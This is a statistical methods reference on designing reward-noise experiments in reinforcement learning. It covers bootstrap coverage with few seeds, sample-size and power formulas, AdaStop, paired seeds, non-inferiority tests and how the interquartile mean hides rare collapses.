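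Some papers treat all runs on all tasks as one sample, without stratifying by task. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this, and although it calls its intervals "bootstrap", it computes them as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Differences between easy and hard tasks then count as uncertainty, though new seeds would not change them. In the small example, this would make the noisy arm's standard error about 30% too large. For a single task with few seeds, the same formula gives intervals that are too narrow, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier.

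### Applying the tools to reward noise

Human-normalised scores measure skill at a game, but a noise study needs to measure loss relative to clean training. A suitable normalised score is

(score − random score) / (average clean score − random score)

which is 1 for no loss and 0 for an agent no better than random play. Subtracting the random score is essential. Random play on Pong averages −20.7, and SPR averages −5.4 in the scores that Micheli and colleagues list. If noise lowered SPR to −8, the formula would give a loss of 17%, whereas dividing −8 by −5.4 would suggest a gain of 48%.

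The formula is unreliable for games where clean training barely beats random play. On Private Eye, SPR averages 86.0, random play 24.9, and humans about 69,600. A trivial drop of 61 points would count as a 100% loss. Researchers therefore need to set a rule for excluding such games before they see the results with reward noise.

The average clean score is itself an estimate from a few seeds, so the bootstrap should recompute it in every resample. Otherwise, the interval will leave out part of the uncertainty.

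A comparison of two arms should use the confidence interval for their difference. Many readers instead check whether the arms' separate intervals overlap, which is stricter than a 5% test. If both arms have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the means differ by 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one arm, so this gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference, or p = 0.006. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of biodiversity statistics, gave a similar result. In a typical case, 95% intervals from equal populations failed to overlap only 0.5% of the time, and 84% intervals came closest to reproducing a 5% test.

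Treating overlapping intervals as evidence of no difference makes real degradation easy to miss and so favours claims of robustness. Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference when two intervals overlap. Their overlapping intervals for Munchausen-IQN and Rainbow cast doubt on the claimed ranking but do not show that the two perform equally well.

The bootstrap should normally resample the clean and noisy arms independently, even if they used the same seed numbers. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores hardly correlated.

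Per-task results should also accompany an aggregate score. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the Atari 100k agent with the best overall mean did worst of those compared on the 13 games where agents trail humans most. They also object that the IQM removes whole games rather than outlying seeds. Patterson and colleagues see this as an advantage when some games are trivial and others nearly impossible. When scores are normalised by the clean score, however, every game starts near 1, so the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards, contains the runs that noise harmed most, including any that collapsed. In the small example, the IQM drops two of the three noisy runs on task D. Reporting the mean as well guards against this because the mean includes every run.

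Recent papers show how to present such results. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains ten seeds per game and lists an interval for each game, with the mean, median and IQM below. One algorithm in its table has a mean of 3.74 and an IQM of 1.46, a sign that a few games dominate the mean. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports all of the measures above on Atari 100k, with stratified bootstrap intervals.

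Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) come closer to the design of a noise study in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They took agents already trained on 17 Atari games and tested them on slightly altered versions of those games. They used three agents per algorithm, and most of the agents came from the algorithms' official repositories. They reported the drop in performance as an IQM with 95% intervals, after subtracting the random score for each version, and gave results for each game in an appendix. Because the same agents played both versions, differences between agents partly cancel out. A reward-noise study loses this advantage because it has to train new agents for each arm.

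### Coverage with three to five seeds

To test whether 95% intervals contain the true value as often as they should, Agarwal and colleagues drew small sets of DER runs from 200 per game and counted how often the interval contained the 200-run result. For aggregates over 26 games, coverage was close to 95% with five to ten runs per game. With three runs, the intervals were too narrow, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a higher nominal level, such as 99%. For single games, they found that at least 20 to 30 runs were needed, and coverage for many games was still too low with 30.

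With three seeds on one task, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the mean covers the true mean only 75% of the time if scores are symmetric around it. A resample consists of the lowest score three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest score. Both probabilities exceed 2.5%, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. It misses the true mean when all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time.

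Pooling many tasks removes part of the problem, because it makes the estimate of the overall spread precise. But with n seeds, the bootstrap still understates the spread by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), however many tasks there are. For a mean over many tasks, the true coverage of a "95%" interval is then about 89% with three seeds, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Multiplying the interval's width by √(n/(n − 1)) corrects this, widening it by 22% with three seeds and 12% with five (this reference's own calculations).

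The four-task example has too few tasks for that correction to be enough. Its bootstrap interval for the mean loss, 4% to 29%, excludes zero, but an interval based on the t distribution, −2% to 35%, includes it.

Skewed scores also make bootstrap intervals inaccurate. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that a correct interval for skewed data extends further toward the long tail than the bootstrap interval does. If reward noise occasionally makes runs collapse, the long tail is on the side of greater loss, so the bootstrap interval understates how large the loss could be.

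Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are much more pessimistic about small samples. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks, enough to treat the results as the true performance, and then simulated studies of 10 to 1,000 seeds. When every task had equal weight, bootstrap intervals became reliable only somewhere between 50 and 100 seeds per task. They advise against relying on such intervals with fewer than 100.

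Jordan and colleagues set a stricter standard than Agarwal and colleagues. They required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, and their correction for this relies on the extreme tails of the bootstrap distribution, which are hard to estimate from small samples. They also used means, which are more sensitive to rare failures than the IQM is. A noise study that compares one clean arm with one noisy arm doesn't need such a strict standard, but Jordan and colleagues' results are the better guide if the study tests several noise rates or its estimate is meant to include rare collapses.

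*How Much, Then Where* (2026) illustrates the problem with using three seeds. It compares two ways of training agents in three environments, resampling first the seeds and then the test items, and all three intervals exclude zero. The paper notes that coverage is only approximate. When all three seeds favour the same method, resampling the seeds alone can never produce an average that favours the other. If the methods did not truly differ, all three seeds would still favour the same one a quarter of the time. The paper relies more on the agreement of all nine comparisons, three seeds in each of three environments. If the nine were independent, they would all agree by chance once in 256 experiments.

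## How many seeds it takes to detect a given degradation

A researcher can estimate the number of seeds before training anything, given the smallest loss worth detecting and a rough idea of how much single runs vary. Call the loss Δ, and the standard deviations of single runs in the clean and noisy arms σ₁ and σ₂. With n seeds per arm, the measured loss has a standard error of

SE = √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / n)

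A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the measured loss is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured loss varies around Δ from one experiment to the next, and in 80% of experiments it is above Δ − 0.84 × SE. For 80% power, that point must lie exactly at the significance threshold, so Δ − 0.84 × SE = 1.96 × SE. Solving for n gives

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

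Because Δ is squared, detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many seeds. The standard deviations are squared too, so cutting them to a third, as Bjorck and colleagues did with an implementation fix, cuts the number of seeds to a ninth. Stricter statistical standards have a smaller effect. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and takes 34% more seeds. A Bonferroni correction for four noise rates replaces 1.96 with 2.50 and takes 42% more.

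The formula treats σ₁ and σ₂ as known, but researchers have to estimate them from the same few runs. When the runs happen to have similar scores, the estimate is too small and an ordinary difference looks significant. The t distribution corrects for this by raising the threshold to 2.78 for three runs per arm, 2.31 for five and 2.10 for ten. In most designs, one extra seed per arm covers the correction, which matters most in very small studies. According to the formula, three seeds per arm can detect a loss of 2.3 standard deviations with 80% power, but with a t-test the loss has to be 3.1.

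### Seeds for three simulated robots

Chen and colleagues report standard errors from 50 seeds, which can be used to plan how many seeds a new experiment needs. The figures below are for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO, on HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They come from a mild noise setting with six reward intervals, in which 10% of rewards moved into a different interval (ω = 0.1). The clean scores have no standard errors, so this setting stands in for the clean one. Multiplying each standard error by √50 gives the standard deviation of single runs.

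| Task | Mean score | Standard error | Standard deviation | Seeds per arm: 10% loss | 25% loss | 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,534.5 | 138.9 | 982 (39% of mean) | 236 | 38 | 10 |
| Hopper | 2,699.0 | 76.3 | 540 (20%) | 63 | 11 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 1,973.3 | 71.8 | 508 (26%) | 104 | 17 | 5 |

(The last four columns are this reference's own calculation and assume the same standard deviation in both arms. For a 10% loss on HalfCheetah, Δ is 253 points. A t-test needs one more seed per arm than each figure shown.)

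The same inputs give the minimum detectable degradation for a fixed number of seeds. This calculation is also this reference's own, but this time it includes the t correction.

| Seeds per arm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119% | 61% | 79% |
| 5 | 78% | 40% | 52% |
| 10 | 51% | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 35% | 18% | 23% |
| 50 | 22% | 11% | 15% |

With three seeds on HalfCheetah, a study could not reliably detect even a total loss of score. Even 50 seeds are too few to reliably detect a 10% loss on any of the three robots. Most studies use far fewer. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the papers at a major 2022 machine learning conference that used MuJoCo, the simulator behind these robots. Of the 18 papers, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

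These seed counts are rough. If scores follow a bell curve, the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from 50 runs means the 236 for HalfCheetah could be anywhere from about 165 to 366. The estimate for Hopper is even less stable. At the same noise rate but with 16 reward intervals instead of six, Chen and colleagues' standard error is 40.7 rather than 76.3, which would cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10% loss from 63 to 18. If scores follow a bell curve, chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap. Either the number of intervals affects the spread of scores, or one arm happened to include a few collapsed runs.

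Researchers who have no published figures for their setup can run a pilot study, but a small pilot can mislead them. Colas and colleagues consider a case in which five pilot runs underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, so the researcher chooses seven seeds per arm when the study needs 17. By this reference's own calculation, an underestimate at least that large happens about one time in six when scores are normally distributed. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more seeds in the main study than the sample-size calculation suggests.

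Their worked example also shows that the number of seeds needed depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. For the two versions of DDPG compared earlier, they calculate that Welch's test would miss a difference of 1,382 points 51% of the time with five seeds per arm and 19% of the time with ten, so they use ten. These figures correspond to a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test would miss the difference about 64% of the time with five seeds and 31% with ten, and would need 13 seeds per arm for 80% power (this reference's calculation, from their standard deviations of 1,341 and 990). A one-sided test is reasonable for reward noise only if the researcher decides beforehand to ignore any gain in performance.

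### When noise widens the spread

The seed table assumes that noise lowers the average score without changing the spread between runs. Chen and colleagues' results for DDPG on Pendulum, a task of swinging a pole up and balancing it, show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Scores on Pendulum are negative, and higher is better.

| Noise rate (ω) | Mean score | Standard error (50 seeds) | Standard deviation |
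|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −157.0 | 3.5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | −166.4 | 7.6 | 54 |
| 0.7 | −322.8 | 34.4 | 243 |
| 0.9 | −786.0 | 62.8 | 444 |

Suppose a researcher runs a pilot at ω = 0.3 and wants to detect the loss that occurs at ω = 0.7, which is 166 points. That is nearly seven times the pilot's standard deviation, so two runs per arm would seem plenty. With the spread that the noisy arm actually has, the formula gives

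7.84 × (24.7² + 243.2²) / 165.8² = 17.05

or 18 seeds per arm, before any t correction (this reference's own calculation). A pilot on clean reward would be misleading for the same reason if clean runs are as consistent as those at ω = 0.3.

Collapsed runs could explain the wider spread. If about a third of the runs at ω = 0.7 fell by some 520 points and the rest were unaffected, the arm would have roughly the mean and standard deviation in the table. Chen and colleagues don't report individual runs for this arm, so this is only one possibility. If it is right, almost no run had a loss close to the average, and about one in seven five-seed arms would include no collapsed run.

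Noise does not always widen the spread. With six reward intervals, PPO's standard error on HalfCheetah was 138.9 at ω = 0.1 and 123.6 at ω = 0.7, even though the mean fell from 2,534.5 to −99.3. On Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, the standard error rose from 0.8 to 7.2. A pilot should therefore test both clean reward and the highest noise rate in the study.

If the spreads differ, the most efficient split gives each arm runs in proportion to its standard deviation. When one arm's standard deviation is three times the other's, giving it three quarters of the runs reduces the variance of the measured loss by 20% compared with an even split (this reference's own calculation).

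### What an exact test can show with three or four runs

A t-test on a handful of runs assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which researchers cannot confirm from so few runs. An exact permutation test does not need this assumption. If noise has no effect, the labels "clean" and "noisy" are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the scores into two arms is equally likely. The researcher computes the gap between the two means for every possible division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

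With three runs per arm, the six runs can be divided between the arms in 20 ways. The most extreme division and its mirror image have equally large gaps, so the two-sided p-value of a permutation test can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The Mann–Whitney test has the same limit. A significant t-test with three runs per arm therefore depends on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve.

With four runs per arm, there are 70 ways to divide the eight runs into two arms, so the lowest p-value a two-sided exact test can give is 2/70, or 0.029. The next lowest is 4/70, or 0.057, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level only if every run in one arm beats every run in the other. Five runs per arm lower the minimum to 2/252, or 0.008. A study that tests four noise rates with a Bonferroni correction needs p-values below 0.0125, so it needs at least five runs per arm. These are the minimums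 for any significant result, and 80% power usually takes many more runs.

### Stopping early with AdaStop

Fixing the number of seeds in advance wastes runs if the degradation turns out to be very large. But testing after every few runs and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false positives. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14% for normally distributed scores.

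The AdaStop procedure of Mathieu and colleagues spreads the 5% risk of a false positive over a planned number of rounds.

1. Choose the number of runs per arm in each round (N), the maximum number of rounds (K) and the overall false-positive risk, such as 5%.
2. Train N agents in each arm and calculate the gap between the arms' total scores.
3. Shuffle the arm labels within each round in every possible way, and recalculate the gap for each shuffle.
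4. Set a threshold so that at most a share 5%/K of all shuffles exceed it. Shuffles that would already have ended the experiment in an earlier round don't count towards this share.
5. If the real gap exceeds the threshold, stop and conclude that the arms differ.
6. Otherwise, train N more agents per arm, add their scores to the earlier ones and repeat steps 3 to 5. After K rounds without a significant gap, stop without having found a difference.

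Each of the K rounds adds at most 5%/K to the risk of a false positive, so the total risk is at most 5%. In Mathieu and colleagues' illustration with N = 5, the results are inconclusive after five and ten runs per agent, and the gap becomes significant after 15.

Mathieu and colleagues also compared SAC with other algorithms, using at most 30 runs each. On HalfCheetah, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO. On Hopper, ten runs separated SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but 30 runs did not separate SAC from PPO. They describe SAC and PPO as performing equally on Hopper, which is stronger than the evidence supports. Even a single test with 30 runs per algorithm has 80% power only for differences of at least 0.74 standard deviations (this reference's own calculation), so a smaller difference could easily go undetected.

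With six rounds of five runs per arm, the experiment can stop after the first round only if every run in one arm beats every run in the other, because each round's share of the false-positive risk is 0.83% and the smallest possible p-value with five runs per arm is 0.79%. With four runs per arm in each round, it can't stop after the first round at all (this reference's own calculations).

AdaStop also suits studies with several noise rates, because it can compare one clean arm with each noisy arm. It first compares the largest gap with the largest gaps that shuffling produces. If that gap is significant, AdaStop removes the comparison and tests the largest remaining gap. Mathieu and colleagues prefer this to a Bonferroni correction, which is often too strict because it ignores the dependence between comparisons.

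AdaStop strictly limits the probability of falsely claiming that two score distributions differ in any way, but for a difference in means the limit holds only approximately, in large samples. This matters for reward noise because if noise widens the spread of scores but leaves the mean unchanged, a small study could wrongly report a loss. Mathieu and colleagues therefore advise choosing N and K so that N × K is at least 30, although an experiment can still stop well before reaching that total. AdaStop also handles only one task at a time.

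Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the degradation, because an experiment is more likely to stop when chance has made the gap look large. A researcher who wants to report the size of the degradation, and not only that it exists, should complete a fixed number of runs or use an estimate that corrects for early stopping.

### Pairing runs by seed

When both arms share their seeds, the researcher can subtract the noisy score from the clean score for each seed and test whether the average difference is zero. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the number of pairs needed is

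n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / Δ²

When both arms have the same standard deviation, a paired comparison needs 1 − ρ times as many seeds per arm as an unpaired one. For a 10% loss on HalfCheetah, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the requirement from 236 seeds per arm to 118, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 24.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* reports correlations this high in a simulated economy, where a government learns to set taxes and 100 households learn how much to work and save. The study compares the economy with and without a universal basic income on 22 shared seeds, and correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the estimated effect on wealth inequality had a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so the effect was statistically significant only with pairing.

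The proposed explanation is that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income changes the details but not the regime. For GDP, the typical difference between runs with and without the basic income on the same seed was less than 15% of the variation across seeds.

Reward-noise experiments may not have this advantage. Agarwal and colleagues and Bjorck and colleagues found hardly any correlation between runs with shared seeds, even when both runs trained on the same reward. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) provide another example in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. In a grid world whose rules change after a hidden sequence of events, they compared an agent that had to infer the sequence with one that was given it from the start. Over 50 shared seeds, the average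 paired difference was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval of −0.3 to 0.1.

That interval is narrow mostly because the runs hardly varied. The separate intervals for the two agents, 83.5 to 83.8 and 83.6 to 83.9, imply that an unpaired interval for the difference would extend about 0.21 points either way, compared with about 0.2 for the paired interval (this reference's own calculation, from rounded figures). Sharing seeds seems to have narrowed the interval very little.

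Pairing can also reduce a small study's power, even when the correlation is zero. A paired t-test estimates the spread from only n differences, so its threshold is higher than an unpaired test's. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* notes that a negative correlation increases the variance but treats pairing as harmless when the correlation is zero, which is true of the variance but not of a t-test with few runs. The next table shows how strong the correlation must be before pairing narrows the confidence interval (this reference's own calculation, for equal standard deviations).

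| Seeds per arm | Threshold, unpaired | Threshold, paired | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |

Small seed counts limit exact tests even more. A paired permutation test can only swap the two labels within each pair, so n pairs give 2ⁿ possible assignments. With five pairs, the minimum two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so reaching 0.05 takes at least six pairs. An unpaired permutation test can reach it with four runs per arm.

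The correlation is also hard to measure. If the sample correlation across 20 pairs is zero, the 95% interval for the true value is about −0.44 to 0.44. Researchers should therefore decide whether to pair before they see the results, because running both analyses and choosing the more favourable one raises the false-positive rate.

Pairing is most promising when the seed controls something that affects both arms alike, such as the layout of a randomly generated maze. Some mazes are harder than others, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. This works only if the two arms share their random numbers. If a program draws the reward noise from the same generator as everything else, the first corrupted reward shifts every later draw, and the arms may no longer get the same mazes. Giving the noise its own generator prevents this.

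### Faster simulators

Another option is to make runs fast enough that researchers can do as many as they need. Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX, which runs the physics simulation and the training together on a GPU. On three tasks that also exist in Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, CRAX simulated 25 to 180 times as many steps per second at its peak. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate that it would take almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

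They used this speed to train eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. On average, the 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The five-seed figure implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. The interval for the difference between two arms of five seeds would extend about 26 percentage points either way (this reference's own calculations).

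Individual tasks differed widely from the average. With ten seeds, the interval extended about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. If both arms of a noise study had the same spread, detecting a 10% loss would take about 9 seeds per arm on the easiest tasks and about 280 on the hardest (this reference's own calculation). These numbers are rough because the widths are averages over eight algorithms and over both rewards and safety costs. Still, a benchmark should probably not use the same number of seeds for every task.

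Older simulators can be fast enough for a well-powered study. Chen and colleagues report that one PPO run on their robots took 26 minutes on an ordinary server processor. Detecting a 10% loss on HalfCheetah with a t-test would take 237 seeds per arm, or 474 runs. At 26 minutes each, these would take about 205 hours, or less than nine days, on one such processor, and they can be run in parallel. A PPO run in CRAX took 13 minutes on a high-end GPU for 500 million steps, 250 times as many as in Chen and colleagues' runs, although on a different task.

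The gain from faster simulation depends on the algorithm. In CRAX, SAC took 41 minutes for the same number of steps, about three times as long as PPO, partly because it repeatedly retrieves past experience and learns from it again. A faster simulator also helps little when most of the computing goes into the neural network, as with large language models.

Results from a new simulator may not carry over to an older one. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made several CRAX tasks harder than the Safety-Gymnasium originals, so the scores are not comparable. A researcher who wants to check a published robustness claim in a faster simulator therefore has to train both the clean and noisy arms there and measure the seed variance again.

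## What it takes to show that noise does no harm

A researcher who trains three agents on clean rewards and three on noisy rewards, and finds no significant difference, has learned little about robustness. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, explains that a p-value above 0.05 means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a nonsignificant test result.

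Because of this mistake, running fewer seeds makes robustness easier to claim. The table below uses the standard deviation for HalfCheetah from the previous section, 39% of the mean score. The middle column gives the chance of finding no significant difference when noise lowers the score by 25%. The last column gives the chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 10% margin when noise does not lower the score. Both columns are this reference's own calculations, for t-tests on normally distributed scores.

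| Seeds per arm | No significant difference, true loss 25% | Non-inferiority shown, true loss 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 8% |
| 5 | 85% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 14% |
| 20 | 49% | 20% |
| 50 | 11% | 36% |
| 186 | under 1% | 80% |

More seeds make an algorithm that really is robust more likely to pass a non-inferiority test. Small studies almost always fail the test. With five seeds and this much spread, the noisy arm would typically have to score about 36% better than the clean arm to pass.

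### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new drug, perhaps one with fewer side effects, is not worse than an old one by an unacceptable margin. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe the method as reversing the usual hypotheses. An ordinary test starts by assuming that the two drugs are equal, but a non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out.

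The result can be read from a confidence interval for the loss. Schumi and Wittes distinguish five outcomes, illustrated here for reward noise with a 10% margin and made-up intervals.

| Interval for the loss | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −12% to −3% | Noise improved the score |
| −6% to 7% | Robust, with no difference shown |
| 2% to 8% | Robust, although noise does a little harm |
| −5% to 18% | Inconclusive |
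| 4% to 21% | Harmful, and robustness not shown |

The 2% to 8% interval shows that "robust" and "harmful" can both be true. The −5% to 18% interval is typical of small studies and is the one researchers are most likely to misreport as robustness.

In the Pendulum results from the previous section, for example, DDPG's average score fell by 9.4 points when the noise rate rose from 0.3 to 0.5, with a standard error of √(3.5² + 7.6²), or 8.4. The difference is not significant in an ordinary test (t = 1.12, p = 0.27). But the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss is 9.4 + 1.67 × 8.4, or about 23 points, so the data support robustness to the extra noise only if the researcher had chosen a margin of more than 23 points in advance (this reference's own calculation).

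An equivalence test also rules out large gains. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks whether the loss and the gain are each significantly smaller than the margin. Both tests must succeed at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −margin and +margin. This is the right test for a claim that noise makes no difference, but a non-inferiority test is enough to show that noise does no harm.

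Lakens's 90% interval allows a 5% risk of wrongly declaring robustness. The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), uses a 95% interval, which lowers the risk to 2.5%.

The number of seeds follows from the same reasoning as before. With a 5% risk, the measured loss must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. If the true loss is zero, this happens in 80% of experiments when the margin equals 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors, so

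n per arm = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ² / margin²

The next table applies this to a 10% margin, using the means and standard deviations from the previous section's seed table. An equivalence test uses 1.28 instead of 0.84, because the measured difference can fall outside the margin in either direction (this reference's own calculations).

| Task | Non-inferiority, 5% risk | Non-inferiority, 2.5% risk | Equivalence, 5% risk | Non-inferiority, 5% risk, true loss 5% |
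|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 186 | 236 | 258 | 743 |
| Hopper | 50 | 63 | 69 | 198 |
| Walker2d | 82 | 104 | 114 | 328 |

The 2.5% column matches the number of seeds needed to detect a 10% loss. *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains that the two calculations are symmetrical for continuous outcomes, because detecting a 10% loss requires an interval centred on 10% to exclude zero, and ruling one out requires an interval centred on zero to exclude 10%. Showing that noise does no harm therefore takes about as many seeds as showing that it does harm.

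The last column is more realistic for many algorithms. If noise lowers performance by 5%, only 5 points separate the true loss from the margin, and the required number of seeds quadruples. The standard formula assumes no loss, so a researcher who expects a small one should account for it when choosing the number of seeds.

To claim robustness at several noise rates, a study must pass the test at every rate. It needs no Bonferroni correction, because it can make a false claim only if the test wrongly passes a rate that does too much harm. But requiring every rate to pass can lower the power. If each of four rates has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is 41% if the results are independent and 80% if they are perfectly correlated.

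### Choosing the margin

A margin should reflect how much loss would matter in practice. On Atari 100k, for example, a 17% loss would erase SPR's lead over DrQ in interquartile mean (IQM), so a 20% margin would be hard to defend in a study of whether noise affects the choice between them. If clean labels are expensive, a researcher might instead base the margin on how much performance they would give up to avoid paying for them.

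When no such reason is available, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. With 100 people per group, this gives an equivalence margin of about 0.41 standard deviations. With five seeds per arm on HalfCheetah, it would give a non-inferiority margin of about 67% of the score (this reference's own calculation), so an agent could lose half its score and still count as robust. Studies with three to ten seeds would do better to follow the European Medicines Agency, which rejects this approach. The agency's draft guideline advises researchers to admit when a study of feasible size cannot exclude a relevant loss, instead of choosing a margin they can achieve.

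A 10% margin is not unusually strict by medical standards, but medical trials enrol far more patients than RL studies train agents. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 0.35 standard deviations among 30 trials with continuous outcomes. Ten percent of the mean score is 0.26 standard deviations on HalfCheetah, 0.39 on Walker2d and 0.50 on Hopper.

Fixing the margin in advance also prevents a researcher who finds an upper limit of 14% from deciding that 15% was acceptable all along.

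### Experiments that could not have found harm

Schumi and Wittes warn that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". In their extreme example, a randomisation error gives both groups the same mixture of treatments, so the trial finds no difference and the new drug passes. A reward-noise study has the same weakness. A bug might leave the "noisy" reward uncorrupted, or training might stop before even the clean agents have learned much, so that noise has little performance to reduce. Running more seeds would make the false conclusion look more precise without correcting it.

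The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect real differences its assay sensitivity. The best way to check it is to add a placebo group, but this is often unethical when an effective drug exists. RL researchers don't have that problem, so they can add an arm trained on a random reward, or on a noise rate known to ruin performance. If that arm scores about as well as the clean one, the experiment could not have shown harm at lower noise rates either. It also helps to check that the clean arm reaches the score others report for the same algorithm.

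Schumi and Wittes describe another problem, "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last but still non-inferior to it. A study could make the same mistake by comparing 20% noise with 10%, then 30% with 20%, and so on. Four successive losses of 10% compound to a total loss of 34%. A study should therefore compare every noise rate with the clean arm.

### Rare collapses

The calculations so far assume normally distributed scores. Suppose instead that noise makes one run in ten collapse and leaves the others unharmed. The chance of seeing no collapse in n seeds is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three seeds, 59% for five and 35% for ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse requires 29 seeds.

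A study with no collapses can still put an upper limit on how common they are. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a rule often called the rule of three: if a complication has occurred in none of n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. They state the rule for n above 30, and the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better for small studies.

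| Runs without a collapse | Rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |

Replacing 0.05 with another value gives the limit for a different confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* treats this flexibility as useful for small early trials. But three runs are uninformative at any confidence level, because even if all three succeed, the algorithm could still collapse more than half the time.

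Rare collapses can also make a non-inferiority test on the mean wrongly indicate robustness. If one run in ten falls to zero and the others barely vary, the true mean loss is 10%, so a test with a 10% margin should pass at most 5% of the time. With ten seeds, no run collapses 35% of the time, and the test then passes because the scores are nearly identical and the interval is very narrow. With 29 seeds, the test passes about 20% of the time, because it can pass even when one run collapses. The measured loss is then 3.4%, with an upper limit of 9.3%, just below the margin (this reference's own calculations).

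Researchers should therefore count collapses separately, using a definition chosen in advance, such as a final score below 20% of the clean mean. Showing that noise causes collapses takes many more runs than observing one collapse. If the clean arm never collapses and the noisy arm collapses 10% of the time, comparing the two proportions with Fisher's exact test requires about 78 seeds per arm for 80% power (this reference's calculation).

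### What the interquartile mean leaves out

The IQM makes such collapses hard to see. In the invented example below, two of the ten noisy runs collapsed.

| Arm | Scores | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93, 95, 97, 98, 99, 101, 102, 103, 105, 107 | 100 | 100 |
| Noisy | 5, 8, 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 104, 107 | 82 | 99.3 |

With ten scores, the usual software drops the lowest two and the highest two when computing the IQM. This removes both collapsed runs, so the IQM is only 0.7% lower with noise, while the mean is 18% lower. The interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) also misses the collapses. It is 5.5 for the clean arm and 5.3 for the noisy arm, so by this measure noise seems to have made training slightly more consistent.

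Agarwal and colleagues designed the IQM to measure typical performance, which it does well. An outlier barely changes it, and its intervals are narrower than the median's. It also reflects more of the scores than the median, which would not change if an agent scored zero on nearly half the tasks. If a practitioner can train several agents and keep one that works, typical performance may be all that matters, and a collapse only wastes computing time.

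That argument is weaker when the reward is noisy. In an experiment, the researcher can use the true reward to identify a collapsed agent. In practice, people train on a noisy reward because the true one is unavailable or expensive, so they may find it harder to tell which agent failed. An IQM can support the claim that noise does not harm a typical run, but not the claim that training is safe under noise. The collapses do show up in Agarwal and colleagues' other measures. With a target of 100, the optimality gap is 1.8 for the clean arm and 19.4 for the noisy arm.

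Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose measures designed specifically for bad outcomes. The main one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. For a chosen share α, it is the average of the scores in the worst α of the distribution:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ the α-quantile of X]

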